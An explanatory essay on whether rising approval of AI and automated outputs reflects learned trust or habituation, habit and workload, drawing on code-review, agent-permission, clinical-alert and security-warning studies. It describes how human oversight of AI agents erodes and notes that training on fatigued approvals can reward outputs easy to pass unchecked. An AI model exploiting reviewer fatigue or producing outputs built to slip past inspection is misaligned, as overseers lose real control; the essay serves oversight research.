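# Learned Trust or Habit? Explaining Why People Approve More of an Automated System's Outputs over Time

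## What an approval rate shows and what it hides

Many organisations have a person review an automated system's outputs before they take effect. A programmer reads AI-written code before it goes into the product, a developer confirms each command before a coding assistant runs it, and a doctor accepts or dismisses warnings from prescribing software. Over months, reviewers often come to approve more of the system's outputs. There are two broad explanations for this. Reviewers may have learned from the system's growing record that it is reliable, or they may have stopped checking because approval has become a reflex or there is too much to review.

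One such record comes from GitHub, a website where programmers publish and review software. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people there who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents (programs that write and submit changes on their own). Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of the reviewers' records to 36.8% in the later half. Most of the other reviews were comments rather than refusals, so the low rate means little, but the rise needs explaining. Perhaps the code got better, since the agents' makers updated them during the same months. Perhaps it was good from the start and the reviewers needed time to find that out. They may also have got into the habit of approving, or had more code waiting for review. Any of these would raise the approval rate. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up on the same reviewers, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026)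 wrote that the cleanest test would be the defect rate of the code after it was accepted, which their data did not include.

### What goes into the rate

The approval rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer lets through. It depends on three quantities that a log of decisions does not normally contain. The error rate is the share of outputs that are faulty or harmful, whether or not anyone notices. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer stops, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer stops. Measuring any of the three requires knowing which outputs were faulty, which is what the reviewer was supposed to determine.

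Scrutiny is the effort a reviewer puts into inspecting an output before deciding. More scrutiny usually raises the detection rate, but a reviewer can read code very carefully and still miss a fault outside their expertise.

An approval rate counts only the outputs people review, so it can change when they start reviewing a different mix of outputs. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in public GitHub projects, the share of AI agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) that received no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026. If the newly reviewed changes were simpler than the ones people were already reviewing, the approval rate would rise even if reviewers' standards stayed the same.

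People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it as it works instead of approving each action beforehand. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its coding agent Claude Code, reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, and a log of approvals would not record those interruptions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, not a decrease in supervision. That seems fair, though people may also interrupt an agent only because it is slow.

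People use the word "trust" for both a feeling and an act. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Approving an output is a behaviour, and workload can change it without changing the attitude. Lee and See used "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. For approvals, trust calibration means bringing one's reliance on a system into line with its reliability, as judged from its record.

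How often people agree with a system is a poor measure of whether their trust is calibrated. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person who accepts every suggestion from an accurate system will do well without ever telling good suggestions from bad ones. Calibration is also limited as a concept, because it presupposes that somebody can judge whether an output was correct, as Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Somebody can judge this for a command that would delete a database, but much less well for advice on a choice whose goals are still unsettled, where the error rate itself has no clear value.

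### Four explanations for a rise

The simplest explanation is that the outputs improved. The reviewer inspects as before, with the same eye for faults, and finds fewer of them.

Learned reliability can raise the approval rate even if the system has not changed. A reviewer new to the system sends back some sound outputs out of caution, and does so less often as the system's track record grows. The reviewer may also inspect less once the chance of an error falls below the checking threshold, which is the probability of error above which inspecting an output is worth the effort. A drop in scrutiny therefore does not by itself rule out learning.

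Approval may instead have become a reflex. Psychologists distinguish habituation, in which repeating a stimulus weakens the response to it, from habit, in which a familiar cue triggers an action without a fresh decision. In both, repetition can change behavior even without evidence that the system is reliable, so the hundredth confirmation box gets less attention than the first even if the previous ninety-nine gave no grounds for confidence. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability of systems that ask for permission.

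According to the workload account, reviewers scrutinize each output less because they have too many to review carefully, and they would read carefully again if they had more time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled after management asked for twice the output. A growing share of human reviews there were silent approvals, meaning approvals without any written comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so even in this case it is not obvious that the lighter review let more faults through.

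People often use the word "fatigue" for both reflex and workload. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) separated the two in a study of software alerts shown to 112 primary care clinicians, with one set of hypotheses about cognitive overload and another about desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. The distinction matters in practice because a lighter caseload should cure overload fairly quickly but may do little for a reflex. Several causes can also operate at once, since a long queue makes it easy to form a habit.

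### The arithmetic

Sound outputs make up one minus the error rate of the total, and the reviewer approves all of them except the false rejections. The rest are faulty, and the reviewer approves those that escape detection. Adding the two groups gives an identity that holds for any reviewer and any system:

approval rate = (1 − error rate) × (1 − false rejection rate) + error rate × (1 − detection rate)

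In a hypothetical example, a system has a 20% error rate, and its reviewer stops 80% of the faulty outputs and 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer therefore approves 80% of all outputs. Approved sound outputs make up 76% of the total (0.80 × 0.95), and approved faulty ones make up 4% (0.20 × 0.20). A year later, the approval rate has risen to 87.5%.

The error rate may have halved to 10% while the reviewer worked exactly as before (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875). Or errors may have stayed at 20% while the reviewer began approving 37.5% of outputs without reading them and reviewed the rest as before (0.375 + 0.625 × 0.80 = 0.875). The counts per 1,000 outputs are as follows.

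| | At the start | Errors halve, review unchanged | Errors unchanged, 37.5% passed unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs approved | 760 | 855 | 775 |
| Sound outputs stopped | 40 | 45 | 25 |
| Faulty outputs stopped | 160 | 80 | 100 |
| Faulty outputs approved | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

At the start, 4% of all outputs were faulty and were approved anyway. That share falls to 2% if the system improved, but rises to 10% if the reviewer began approving some outputs unread, because the reviewer then catches only 50% of faults instead of 80%. The 10% and 50% figures assume that the reviewer skips outputs at random. A reviewer who skipped only the safest ones would miss far fewer faults.

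Learning can produce the same curve. Suppose the error rate stays at 10%, and a wary newcomer rejects 80% of the faulty outputs and 13.3% of the sound ones, for an approval rate of 80%. If the newcomer gets to know the system and rejects only 5% of sound outputs, while still rejecting 80% of faulty ones, approval rises to 87.5%. Approved faulty outputs remain 2% of all outputs.

Epidemiologists meet the same problem with medical tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review a standard way to work back from the share of people who test positive to the share who are ill. Put "the reviewer stops it" in place of "the test is positive", and the formula becomes:

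error rate = (rejection rate − false rejection rate) ÷ (detection rate − false rejection rate)

The rejection rate is one minus the approval rate, so here it is 12.5%. The error rate an analyst infers from it depends on what they assume about the reviewer. Assuming the reviewer detects 80% of errors and falsely rejects 5% of correct outputs gives an error rate of 10%. Assuming 50% and 3.125%, the figures for the reviewer who skips, gives 20% from the same log.

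The correction can be large in real data. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, but the corrected estimate was 2.4%. They could make the correction because a separate validation study had compared the rapid test with a more accurate one. Without such data, an analyst can only try a range of plausible values. If the reviewer stops faulty and sound outputs at the same rate, the formula fails because it divides by zero. This happens, for example, when a person approves everything, so the approval rate is 100% whatever the system does.

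The identity does rule out some combinations. If the error rate is 20%, a perfect reviewer would approve 80% of outputs. An approval rate of 87.5% then means that at least 7.5% of all outputs were faulty but approved, so the reviewer caught at most 62.5% of the faulty ones. The 20% has to come from evidence other than the approvals.

People can approve outputs at close to the rate a perfect reviewer would and still judge them poorly. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants accepted 69.5% of the advice, slightly below the 75% a perfect judge would have accepted. But they overrode about 28% of the correct advice and caught only about 39% of the wrong advice, so about 15% of all the advice was wrong but accepted. Some participants also saw the system's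 separate assessments of the car's photographs and its specifications. They accepted more advice when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement had no bearing on accuracy. They were no better at telling good advice from bad.

A high approval rate can be mistaken for a sign of habit when most requests deserve approval. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic argues for replacing permission prompts with an automatic check. It reports that users approve 97% of the prompts and suggests that many are clicking by reflex, but it also grants that most of the commands are probably safe. If 3% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve exactly 97%. Better evidence for Anthropic's reading comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were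 shown.

### What depends on the answer

A manager who sees approvals climb to 87.5% has to decide what to do about the reviewer. If the system has improved, the check is working well, and spending less on it may be sensible. Extra inspections and rotas would waste the time of people who have judged the system correctly. If the reviewer has stopped reading, one in ten outputs is now faulty but approved, and cutting the check further would formalize the lack of review.

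Rules about human oversight face the same difficulty. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when human approvals are a formality, the system is in effect more autonomous than its policy states. In Britain this can have legal consequences. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warns in *Human review* that review without substance may deprive people of their right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects. It expects organisations to keep reviewers' caseloads manageable and to log each override of the system and the reasons for it. The reasons could help an investigator, but the number of overrides alone is as ambiguous as the number of approvals, since few overrides could mean few errors or few inspections.

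Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time. They take a decline to suggest that people are acquiescing more, not that the agent has improved. That inference is unsafe from the rate alone, because in the worked example disagreement falls from 20% to 12.5% whether the system improves or the reviewer stops reading. They also recommend planting known errors, which would help distinguish the two explanations. Their warning about training is easier to accept. Developers often use approvals as a sign of success when they evaluate or retrain a system, and if tired reviewers supplied those approvals, the training can reward outputs that are easy to approve without careful checking.

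Medicine has had a similar measurement problem for years with warnings on doctors' screens, though there the reflex is to dismiss rather than approve. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of such warnings. Override and acceptance rates were among the most common measures, but only three of the reviews reported how many responses were appropriate, and only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue. The paper recommends looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which requires someone to judge individual cases.

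## What a reviewer who learns from experience would do

To judge whether a reviewer has learned to trust a system or is approving its outputs out of habit, an investigator needs a standard of comparison, usually a rational benchmark. This benchmark describes how a reviewer would behave if they drew the right conclusions from the system's record and spent time only where it was worthwhile. It combines an estimate of the error rate that changes with experience and a rule for when an output is worth inspecting.

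### Estimating the error rate

A new reviewer does not know a system's error rate but usually has some idea of it. A Beta distribution expresses such an idea with two numbers, which work like counts of faulty and sound outputs the reviewer has already seen. A reviewer who starts with Beta(2, 8) expects errors as often as someone who had seen 2 faulty outputs and 8 sound ones, so the estimate is 20%. Each output the reviewer then checks adds one to the matching count:

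estimated error rate = (2 + faulty outputs found) ÷ (10 + outputs checked)

A reviewer who starts with Beta(2, 8) expects 20% of outputs to contain errors, and ten sound outputs in a row lower that estimate to 10% (2 ÷ 20). A reviewer who starts with Beta(20, 80) also expects 20% errors but is more confident in that estimate, and needs 100 sound outputs to reach 10%.

Early outputs change the reviewer's estimate the most. With a Beta(2, 8) prior, the first output moves the estimate by 1/11 of the gap between what the reviewer expected and what happened, while the twenty-third moves it by only 1/33.

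### When an inspection is worth its cost

An inspection pays off only if the output is faulty and the reviewer notices the fault. The reviewer should therefore inspect when

error probability × detection rate × loss > cost of inspection

Suppose an inspection takes 3 minutes and catches 80% of faults, and a fault that gets through takes 60 minutes to repair later. At the start, an inspection saves 9.6 minutes on average (0.20 × 0.80 × 60), which is well worth 3. At the checking threshold, the saving equals the cost:

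checking threshold = 3 ÷ (0.80 × 60) = 6.25%

The reviewer reaches 6.25% after 22 fault-free outputs (2 ÷ 32). One fault before then would delay this by 16 outputs (3 ÷ 48).

This assumes that the reviewer eventually finds out whether each inspected output was sound. Often they know only that they found nothing wrong. Because their inspections miss a fifth of faults, a clean inspection is weaker evidence than knowing the output was sound, and they need about 29 clean inspections instead of 22. The rule also leaves out the loss from rejecting sound outputs, and including it would raise the threshold.

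So a perfectly rational reviewer inspects everything for a few weeks and then stops. Someone who measured only effort could not distinguish this reviewer from one who had stopped paying attention.

Real reviewers handle outputs with different stakes, so their scrutiny should fall gradually, starting where mistakes are cheap. With the other numbers unchanged, the size of the loss makes a large difference:

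| Loss from an unnoticed fault | Checking threshold | Fault-free outputs before checking stops |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 25% | None: inspection is never worthwhile |
| 60 minutes | 6.25% | 22 |
| 600 minutes | 0.625% | 310 |

A reviewer deciding whether to inspect an output also weighs what else they could do with the time. If a backlog makes each minute twice as valuable, the threshold doubles to 12.5% and the reviewer stops inspecting after 6 sound outputs. A busy reviewer can therefore check less than an idle one without either making a mistake.

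All of this requires somebody to put numbers on the possible outcomes. Benk and Sokol have doubts about calibration, and also about Bayesian reasoning of this kind. They note that Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory behind it, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory where the possible states and consequences are unknown. In such cases there may be no threshold to calculate.

### Why some checks should continue

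A reviewer who stops checking outputs also stops learning how often the system makes errors. When the reviewer's estimate of the error rate reaches 6.25%, it is an average over many possible rates, and there is still a 41% chance that the true rate is higher.

Suppose the true fault rate is 10%, so that inspecting would save a net 1.8 minutes per output. About one reviewer in ten would see 22 sound outputs in a row and stop inspecting. They would then keep losing time, because they would have no further inspection results to correct their estimate. Too much trust is therefore harder to correct than too much suspicion, which leads a reviewer to keep checking and find out they were wrong. Some faults show up without inspection, such as those that crash a program, but a security hole can stay hidden for years.

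The trap is worse if reliability can change, for example because an AI company updates its model. Suppose the error rate is 2% and an update raises it to 20%. A reviewer who spot-checks one output in ten spends 3 minutes on each check and, before the update, saves about 1 minute per check on average. The checks therefore take about 200 minutes more than they save per 1,000 outputs. After the update, the reviewer loses an average of 6.6 minutes on each output passed unread, compared with inspecting it. If there is one such update per 1,000 outputs, the spot checks save time overall if they help the reviewer notice it more than about 30 outputs sooner. On average, they would find the first fault about 60 outputs after the update, probably much sooner than a reviewer who never checked would notice a hidden problem.

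The reviewer should choose at random which outputs to check. Someone who checks only the outputs that look suspicious learns how reliable those are, but little about the rest.

The reviewer also has to give older outputs less weight. After 200 sound outputs, a reviewer who counted every past output equally would need to find 12 faults in a row before the estimate rose above 6.25% again. Two would be enough for a reviewer who counted only the latest 50 outputs.

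### Missed faults and the charge of complacency

Psychologists who study automation call it "complacency" when someone monitors a machine too little because it seems reliable. They have often inferred it from faults that people missed in laboratory tasks. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed faults do not show complacency. A person with several things to watch cannot look at everything at once, and should look least often at whatever rarely fails. Even with a perfect schedule, they will miss some faults that occur between looks. To prove complacency, an investigator has to show that the person monitored less than an optimal observer would have.

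The argument also applies to people who approve outputs. In the worked example, a reviewer who stops checking after 22 sound outputs lets through every later fault that spot checks don't catch. Counting the faults would make this reviewer look negligent, although each decision was right given the evidence and the trade-offs.

Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation consultancy, quotes Moray and Inagaki's further objection that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design". It also describes safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones's proposal to ask instead whether people saw the risk and whether they were willing to accept it. In the benchmark, seeing the risk corresponds to the estimated error rate, and accepting it corresponds to the checking threshold.

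One of the article's cases shows why it helps to ask about them separately. In 2015, a crew working on a railway near Doncaster in England walked back from their worksite while trains were still running, and came to no harm. After lunch they assumed it would be safe to do so again, and a train nearly hit them. They had learned far too much from one safe walk. For a reviewer who starts with Beta(2, 8), a single safe result lowers the estimate only from 20% to 18%. The threshold is also extremely low when a life is at stake.

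In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. They modelled a flight simulation in which people handled several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it in a way that incurred a higher penalty, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that they were growing complacent. This seems a good reason to look at trends as well as levels, though some of the improvement may have come from practice at the simulation rather than from learning about the automation.

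The best strategy depends on the model used to derive it. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, it was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the threshold rule a more reliable system needs less checking. An investigator who claims that a reviewer monitors too little should therefore state the task and costs assumed.

### When ignoring a warning pays

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that computer users are right to reject much security advice, because following it burdens them more than the attacks do. He was responding to security experts, who have often called users lazy for ignoring warnings and choosing weak passwords. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses 10 hours. Spread over all users, the loss is about one second per person per day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day takes more time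 than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

Herley made a similar calculation for PayPal. Its fraud losses came to about $8.8 million a year across 70 million active users, or roughly 13 cents each. At the minimum wage, that would pay for about one minute of each user's time per year, which would have to cover all the security advice the user received.

Herley's most extreme example was the browser warning about a problem with a website's security certificate. As far as he could determine, every such warning users saw was a false alarm. If so, the probability of a real problem was close to zero, and users following the threshold rule would also have clicked through.

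This shows that ignoring the warnings was a good policy, but it doesn't show how people came to adopt it. Herley assumed that users implicitly weigh the drawbacks of heeding warnings against the benefits. Someone who had learned that the warnings were false would have behaved the same way as someone who clicked by reflex. Their behavior could have differed only if an occasional warning had been real.

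Herley's argument also depends on who bears the losses. Banks usually refunded victims of online fraud, and US rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days. Reviewers are often in a similar position because somebody else repairs the faults they miss. If the reviewer in the worked example bears only a tenth of the 60-minute loss, their own checking threshold is 62.5% instead of 6.25%, and they have no selfish reason to inspect anything. They may know exactly how reliable the system is and still check far less than their employer wants.

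### Trust as an end to questioning

In the benchmark, trust is a low estimate of the error rate, which the next piece of evidence can change. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a different kind of trust, in which a person stops asking whether something will do its job. A novice climber tests the rope and has to talk themselves into relying on it, while an experienced climber gives the rope no thought and concentrates on the climb. Nguyen analyses this attitude as a disposition to accept immediately that the rope will hold and a disposition to deflect questions about that acceptance. He argues that people need such an attitude because their minds are limited and they cannot keep re-examining everything they depend on.

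Nguyen separates trusting something without question from a person's reasons for coming to trust it that way. A climber can decide to trust a rope because it has held many times, and then stop questioning it. This makes it harder to treat learning and not checking as opposites. A reviewer may have checked hundreds of outputs carefully before coming to trust the system, and their approvals afterwards would look like those of someone who had never checked.

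Trust is dangerous because it disposes a reviewer to deflect questions. Nguyen holds that evidence can still overturn trust, but that it has to be considerably stronger than evidence that would merely count against a belief. A trusting reviewer might therefore dismiss the first signs that a system had got worse, when by the benchmark they should already be inspecting more.

Other philosophers tie trust more closely to evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, "doxastic" accounts hold that trusting someone to do something involves believing that they will do it. Beliefs ought to change with the evidence, so on these accounts trust should too. Elizabeth Fricker demanded more in "Against Gullibility" (1994), where she argued that a listener should keep assessing a speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, although this can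 happen without conscious effort. If the same applies to software, a reviewer who accepts outputs without any monitoring is being gullible, however good the software's record.

Annette Baier thought monitoring could harm trust, which she compared to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The encyclopedia describes someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car, which suggests the trust has gone. Karen Jones held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, is closer to Nguyen and treats trust as a basic stance that comes before justified belief and can extend to objects. That is plausible for trust in one's own eyesight, but less so for newly installed software, which a reviewer can test before relying on it.

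Much of this dispute is about which attitude should be called "trust", and a reviewer can decide how much to check without settling that question. One of Nguyen's examples suggests a way to combine trust with monitoring. A memory researcher can study how fallible human memory is, including her own, and still not doubt her recollection of what she had for breakfast. Similarly, a team could audit a random sample of a system's outputs each month while its reviewers accept most outputs without question.

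### Whether people learn reliability

Two recent studies tested whether people learn how reliable an AI system is by using it. In the first, *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged an AI's answers over 50 trials. Participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI thought had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out whether their judgement was right. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time.

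Participants who saw a standard confidence score accepted 72% of correct AI answers in the first ten trials and 90% in the last ten. Their acceptance of wrong answers fell from 48% to 18%. Half the answers were wrong, so these figures imply that the overall approval rate fell from about 60% to 54%. People who accept too many of a system's outputs at first may therefore approve fewer as they learn to judge it well.

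Participants also learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident. They had more trouble when the researchers reversed the confidence scores, so that a high score meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Reviewers might have similar difficulty with a system whose most polished code was its least reliable.

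Li and Steyvers explained the learning with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model in psychology in which people adjust a belief in proportion to how surprised they are. For a person's general trust in the AI, the rule is:

new trust = old trust + learning rate × (outcome − expected accuracy)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. A second equation adjusts how much weight the person gives to the AI's confidence. The model matched 75% of participants' decisions. Its learning rate stays fixed, whereas a reviewer who keeps Beta counts reacts less and less to each new output. A fixed rate makes the estimate less steady but lets it adapt faster when a system changes.

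These participants found out the truth after every trial, which few reviewers do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this feedback matters. Its participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each and answered again. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

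When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Jones and colleagues found no benefit from a record of being helpful. A reviewer who stops checking and never hears about the faults they missed is in much the same position as the participants without feedback.

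Even with feedback, people learned only roughly how reliable an assistant was. In the first experiment (123 participants), Jones and colleagues found no clear difference between reliance on an assistant that had been right half the time and reliance on one that had always been wrong. But four conversations are not much to learn from. A reviewer who started with a Beta(2, 8) prior would estimate the error rate at 29% after two wrong answers out of four and at 43% after four, so even the benchmark would not distinguish sharply between the two assistants.

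Reliance also tended to start high and to fall only when participants saw evidence of errors. This is a problem for the view that approvals rise because reviewers learn that the system is reliable, since reviewers would have to start out wary. Li and Steyvers likewise estimated that their participants initially treated an AI that reported 50% confidence as about 65% accurate. But a programmer responsible for a product may well be more cautious at first than a student answering quiz questions, who has little to lose. An investigator can check for this early caution in a real record by counting the sound outputs the reviewer rejected in the first months.

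### What the benchmark predicts

If reviewers have learned a system's reliability and act on it, even roughly as the benchmark describes, their records should show the following:

- Scrutiny falls as evidence of sound outputs builds up. The mere number of weeks or approvals makes no difference, and a reviewer who never finds out which outputs were faulty has no grounds for checking less.
- Finding a fault delays the fall in scrutiny or reverses it, especially early on, when the reviewer has little other evidence.
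- Scrutiny falls first where faults are rare or cheap to repair. Reviewers go on inspecting outputs that could do serious damage for much longer.
- Reviewers still catch about as many of the faults in the outputs they do inspect. The additional missed faults are in outputs they chose to skip.
- If reviewers have learned to tell good outputs from bad ones, they reject fewer sound outputs without letting more faulty ones through.
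- Scrutiny rises again once reviewers have evidence that the system has become less reliable, or when the stakes go up.
- Reviewers inspect more when inspection becomes quicker or they have more time.
- Changing the look of an approval request has no effect unless the new look tells reviewers something about the risk.
- Where reliability can change, reviewers continue to make occasional checks, including on outputs that look safe.

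## How repetition can turn inspection into a reflex

Habituation (a weaker response to a repeated stimulus) and habit (an action that a familiar cue triggers) could each lead a reviewer to inspect less, whether or not the system has proved reliable. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on security warnings and hospital alerts.

### The features of habituation

The psychologists Thompson and Spencer listed the features of habituation in 1966, and Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009. Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* summarises the original list for students. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) gives an adapted version with ten features, four of which are especially useful for judging a reviewer.

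The response to a repeated stimulus declines, usually fast at first, and then levels off. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response recovers at least partly. The decline is fairly specific to the stimulus, so a stimulus that looks different still gets a response. A novel stimulus can also revive the response to the old one, an effect psychologists call dishabituation.

Suppose a developer has confirmed hundreds of commands in the same grey box and now barely looks at it. If this is habituation, the developer should read the box more carefully after a week's holiday, and should also notice a box with a new layout. An unrelated but alarming pop-up might even make them read the next grey box properly. Tiredness and learned reliability should affect the developer's attention differently:

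| Event | Habituation | Tiredness | Learned reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar boxes | Attention falls | Attention falls | Attention falls if the commands prove sound |
| A week's pause | Partly recovers | Recovers | Stays low, unless the system may have changed |
| A new look, same risk | Recovers | Stays low | Stays low |
| An unrelated striking pop-up | Recovers for the old box | Mostly stays low | Stays low |

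The decline alone therefore doesn't distinguish between learning, fatigue and habit. Recovery after a pause counts against learning, but it could reflect either fatigue or habit, since rest also helps a tired person. Recovery after a change in the box's appearance is stronger evidence of habit, because a tired developer would be inattentive to any box, and a developer who had learned how reliable the system is would have no reason to care about the layout.

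The speed of the decline can also help distinguish habituation from learned trust. Habituation is usually faster when the stimuli come close together, whereas a hundred sound commands are about equally good evidence of reliability whether they arrive in a day or a month. Habituation also tends to develop faster the second time, after the original response has recovered.

A pause may reduce habituation less if the reviewer returns to the same desk and screen. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can be tied to the setting in which it developed. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* describes a mathematical model in which some habituation fades with time and some persists as long as the context stays the same.

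### Habituation and habit

A habituated reviewer notices the box less, while a reviewer with a habit may still notice it, but seeing it triggers the click. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) places the two at opposite ends of the process of handling a warning, with habituation affecting attention and habit affecting behaviour. A habit also requires an action that has repeatedly led to a satisfactory result, such as getting rid of the box, whereas habituation can occur even if the person does nothing.

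Doctors' responses to prescribing alerts may be habits in this sense. In *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2017) proposed that when doctors get too many alerts, cues in their surroundings come to trigger overrides with little conscious intention. They also argued that researchers who treat a high override rate as a sign of useless alerts are assuming that doctors read the alerts and judge them irrelevant.

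Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, looked for such habits in the records of 1,152 doctors at a Singapore hospital campus. The hospital had introduced an alert about patients whose urinary catheters had been in place for a long time. Doctors dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts. Their average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at the first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

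The researchers calculated each doctor's habit strength with this rule:

new habit strength = old habit strength + learning rate × (action − old habit strength)

The action is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise. The rule has the same form as the one Li and Steyvers used for trust in an AI, but its only input is what the doctor did, while theirs used whether the AI was right. With a learning rate of 0.05, a doctor who starts at zero reaches a habit strength of 0.64 after 20 dismissals in a row and 0.95 after 60, whether or not any of the alerts deserved attention.

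Doctors with greater habit strength were more likely to dismiss the next alert, and to do so within a second or two. This is consistent with habit, but habit strength is in effect a running average of past dismissals, so a doctor who had decided the alert was useless would score just as high. The alert also kept reappearing for the same patient until someone acted on it, so a quick dismissal may mean the doctor remembered the case. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that habit caused the dismissals.

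### Warnings in a brain scanner

Experiments can control what people see and how often, and Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and their colleagues ran a series of them on security warnings. *Your Memory is Working Against You* (Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016), an eye-tracking study, found that people habituated less to a "polymorphic" warning, which repeatedly changes its appearance, than to a conventional one. It used a single session, so it could not show whether attention recovers overnight or whether people eventually get used to the changes too.

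Vance and colleagues followed it with a five-day experiment. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner at the same time each day while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw each of 40 security warnings four times a day and rated how severe it was. Half the warnings never changed. The other half varied, appearing with a warning symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle or with a zoom. The researchers also mixed in 20 new pictures of ordinary software every day. Tiredness should dull the response to new pictures as well as repeated ones, so comparing the two let the researchers separate tiredness from habituation.

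Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated. The average number of fixations, or pauses of the eye on part of the image, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the count by about 0.31 for the fixed warnings and 0.20 for the changing ones. Overnight, the count rose by about 0.37 on average, roughly half of the day's decline. The overnight recovery in brain activity was no longer statistically significant by the fifth day.

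None of these warnings had any consequences, so participants could not learn how often the warnings were right. But they had good reason to look less at a picture they had already read four times. A reviewer's problem is different because the command changes while the box around it stays the same.

An earlier experiment, which Vance and colleagues summarise, is closer to that problem. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people a rapid series of identical dialog boxes and then changed the text, and only 14% noticed immediately. The following year they found that showing a box more often cut the share who noticed such a change to about a third.

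### Warnings in the field

Vance and colleagues then tested what people do, as well as where they look. They secretly built an app store and had 102 students use it on their own phones for three weeks. Each weekday the students installed and ranked three little-known apps. Before each installation, a prompt listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked to delete photos, charge purchases to a credit card, record from the microphone at any time or sell browsing data. They had also used a quiz to check that the students knew this list.

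Students saw fewer than five prompts a day on average, and about 37% of them included a forbidden permission. At the start, students refused 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design refused 55%, and those who saw changing designs refused 76%.

Among students who saw the fixed design, the detection rate fell by 32 percentage points, although the apps were as risky as before. If these students accepted every safe app and 37% of prompts were risky throughout, their approval rate rose from about 68% to 80%. Someone who saw only the approvals might conclude that the students had learned to trust a good app store.

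Students were also more likely to refuse a risky app after at least a day without prompts. This evidence is weaker because it is statistically significant only in a test for an effect in one direction.

The students may have learned that the warnings were empty, since none of them came to harm from a risky app. Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had the same uneventful experience, yet the group with changing designs kept refusing far more often. On these figures, about two-thirds of the fall in the other group (21 of 32 points) was associated with the unchanging design. The remaining 11 points could come from learning, some habituation to the changing designs or declining interest in the task.

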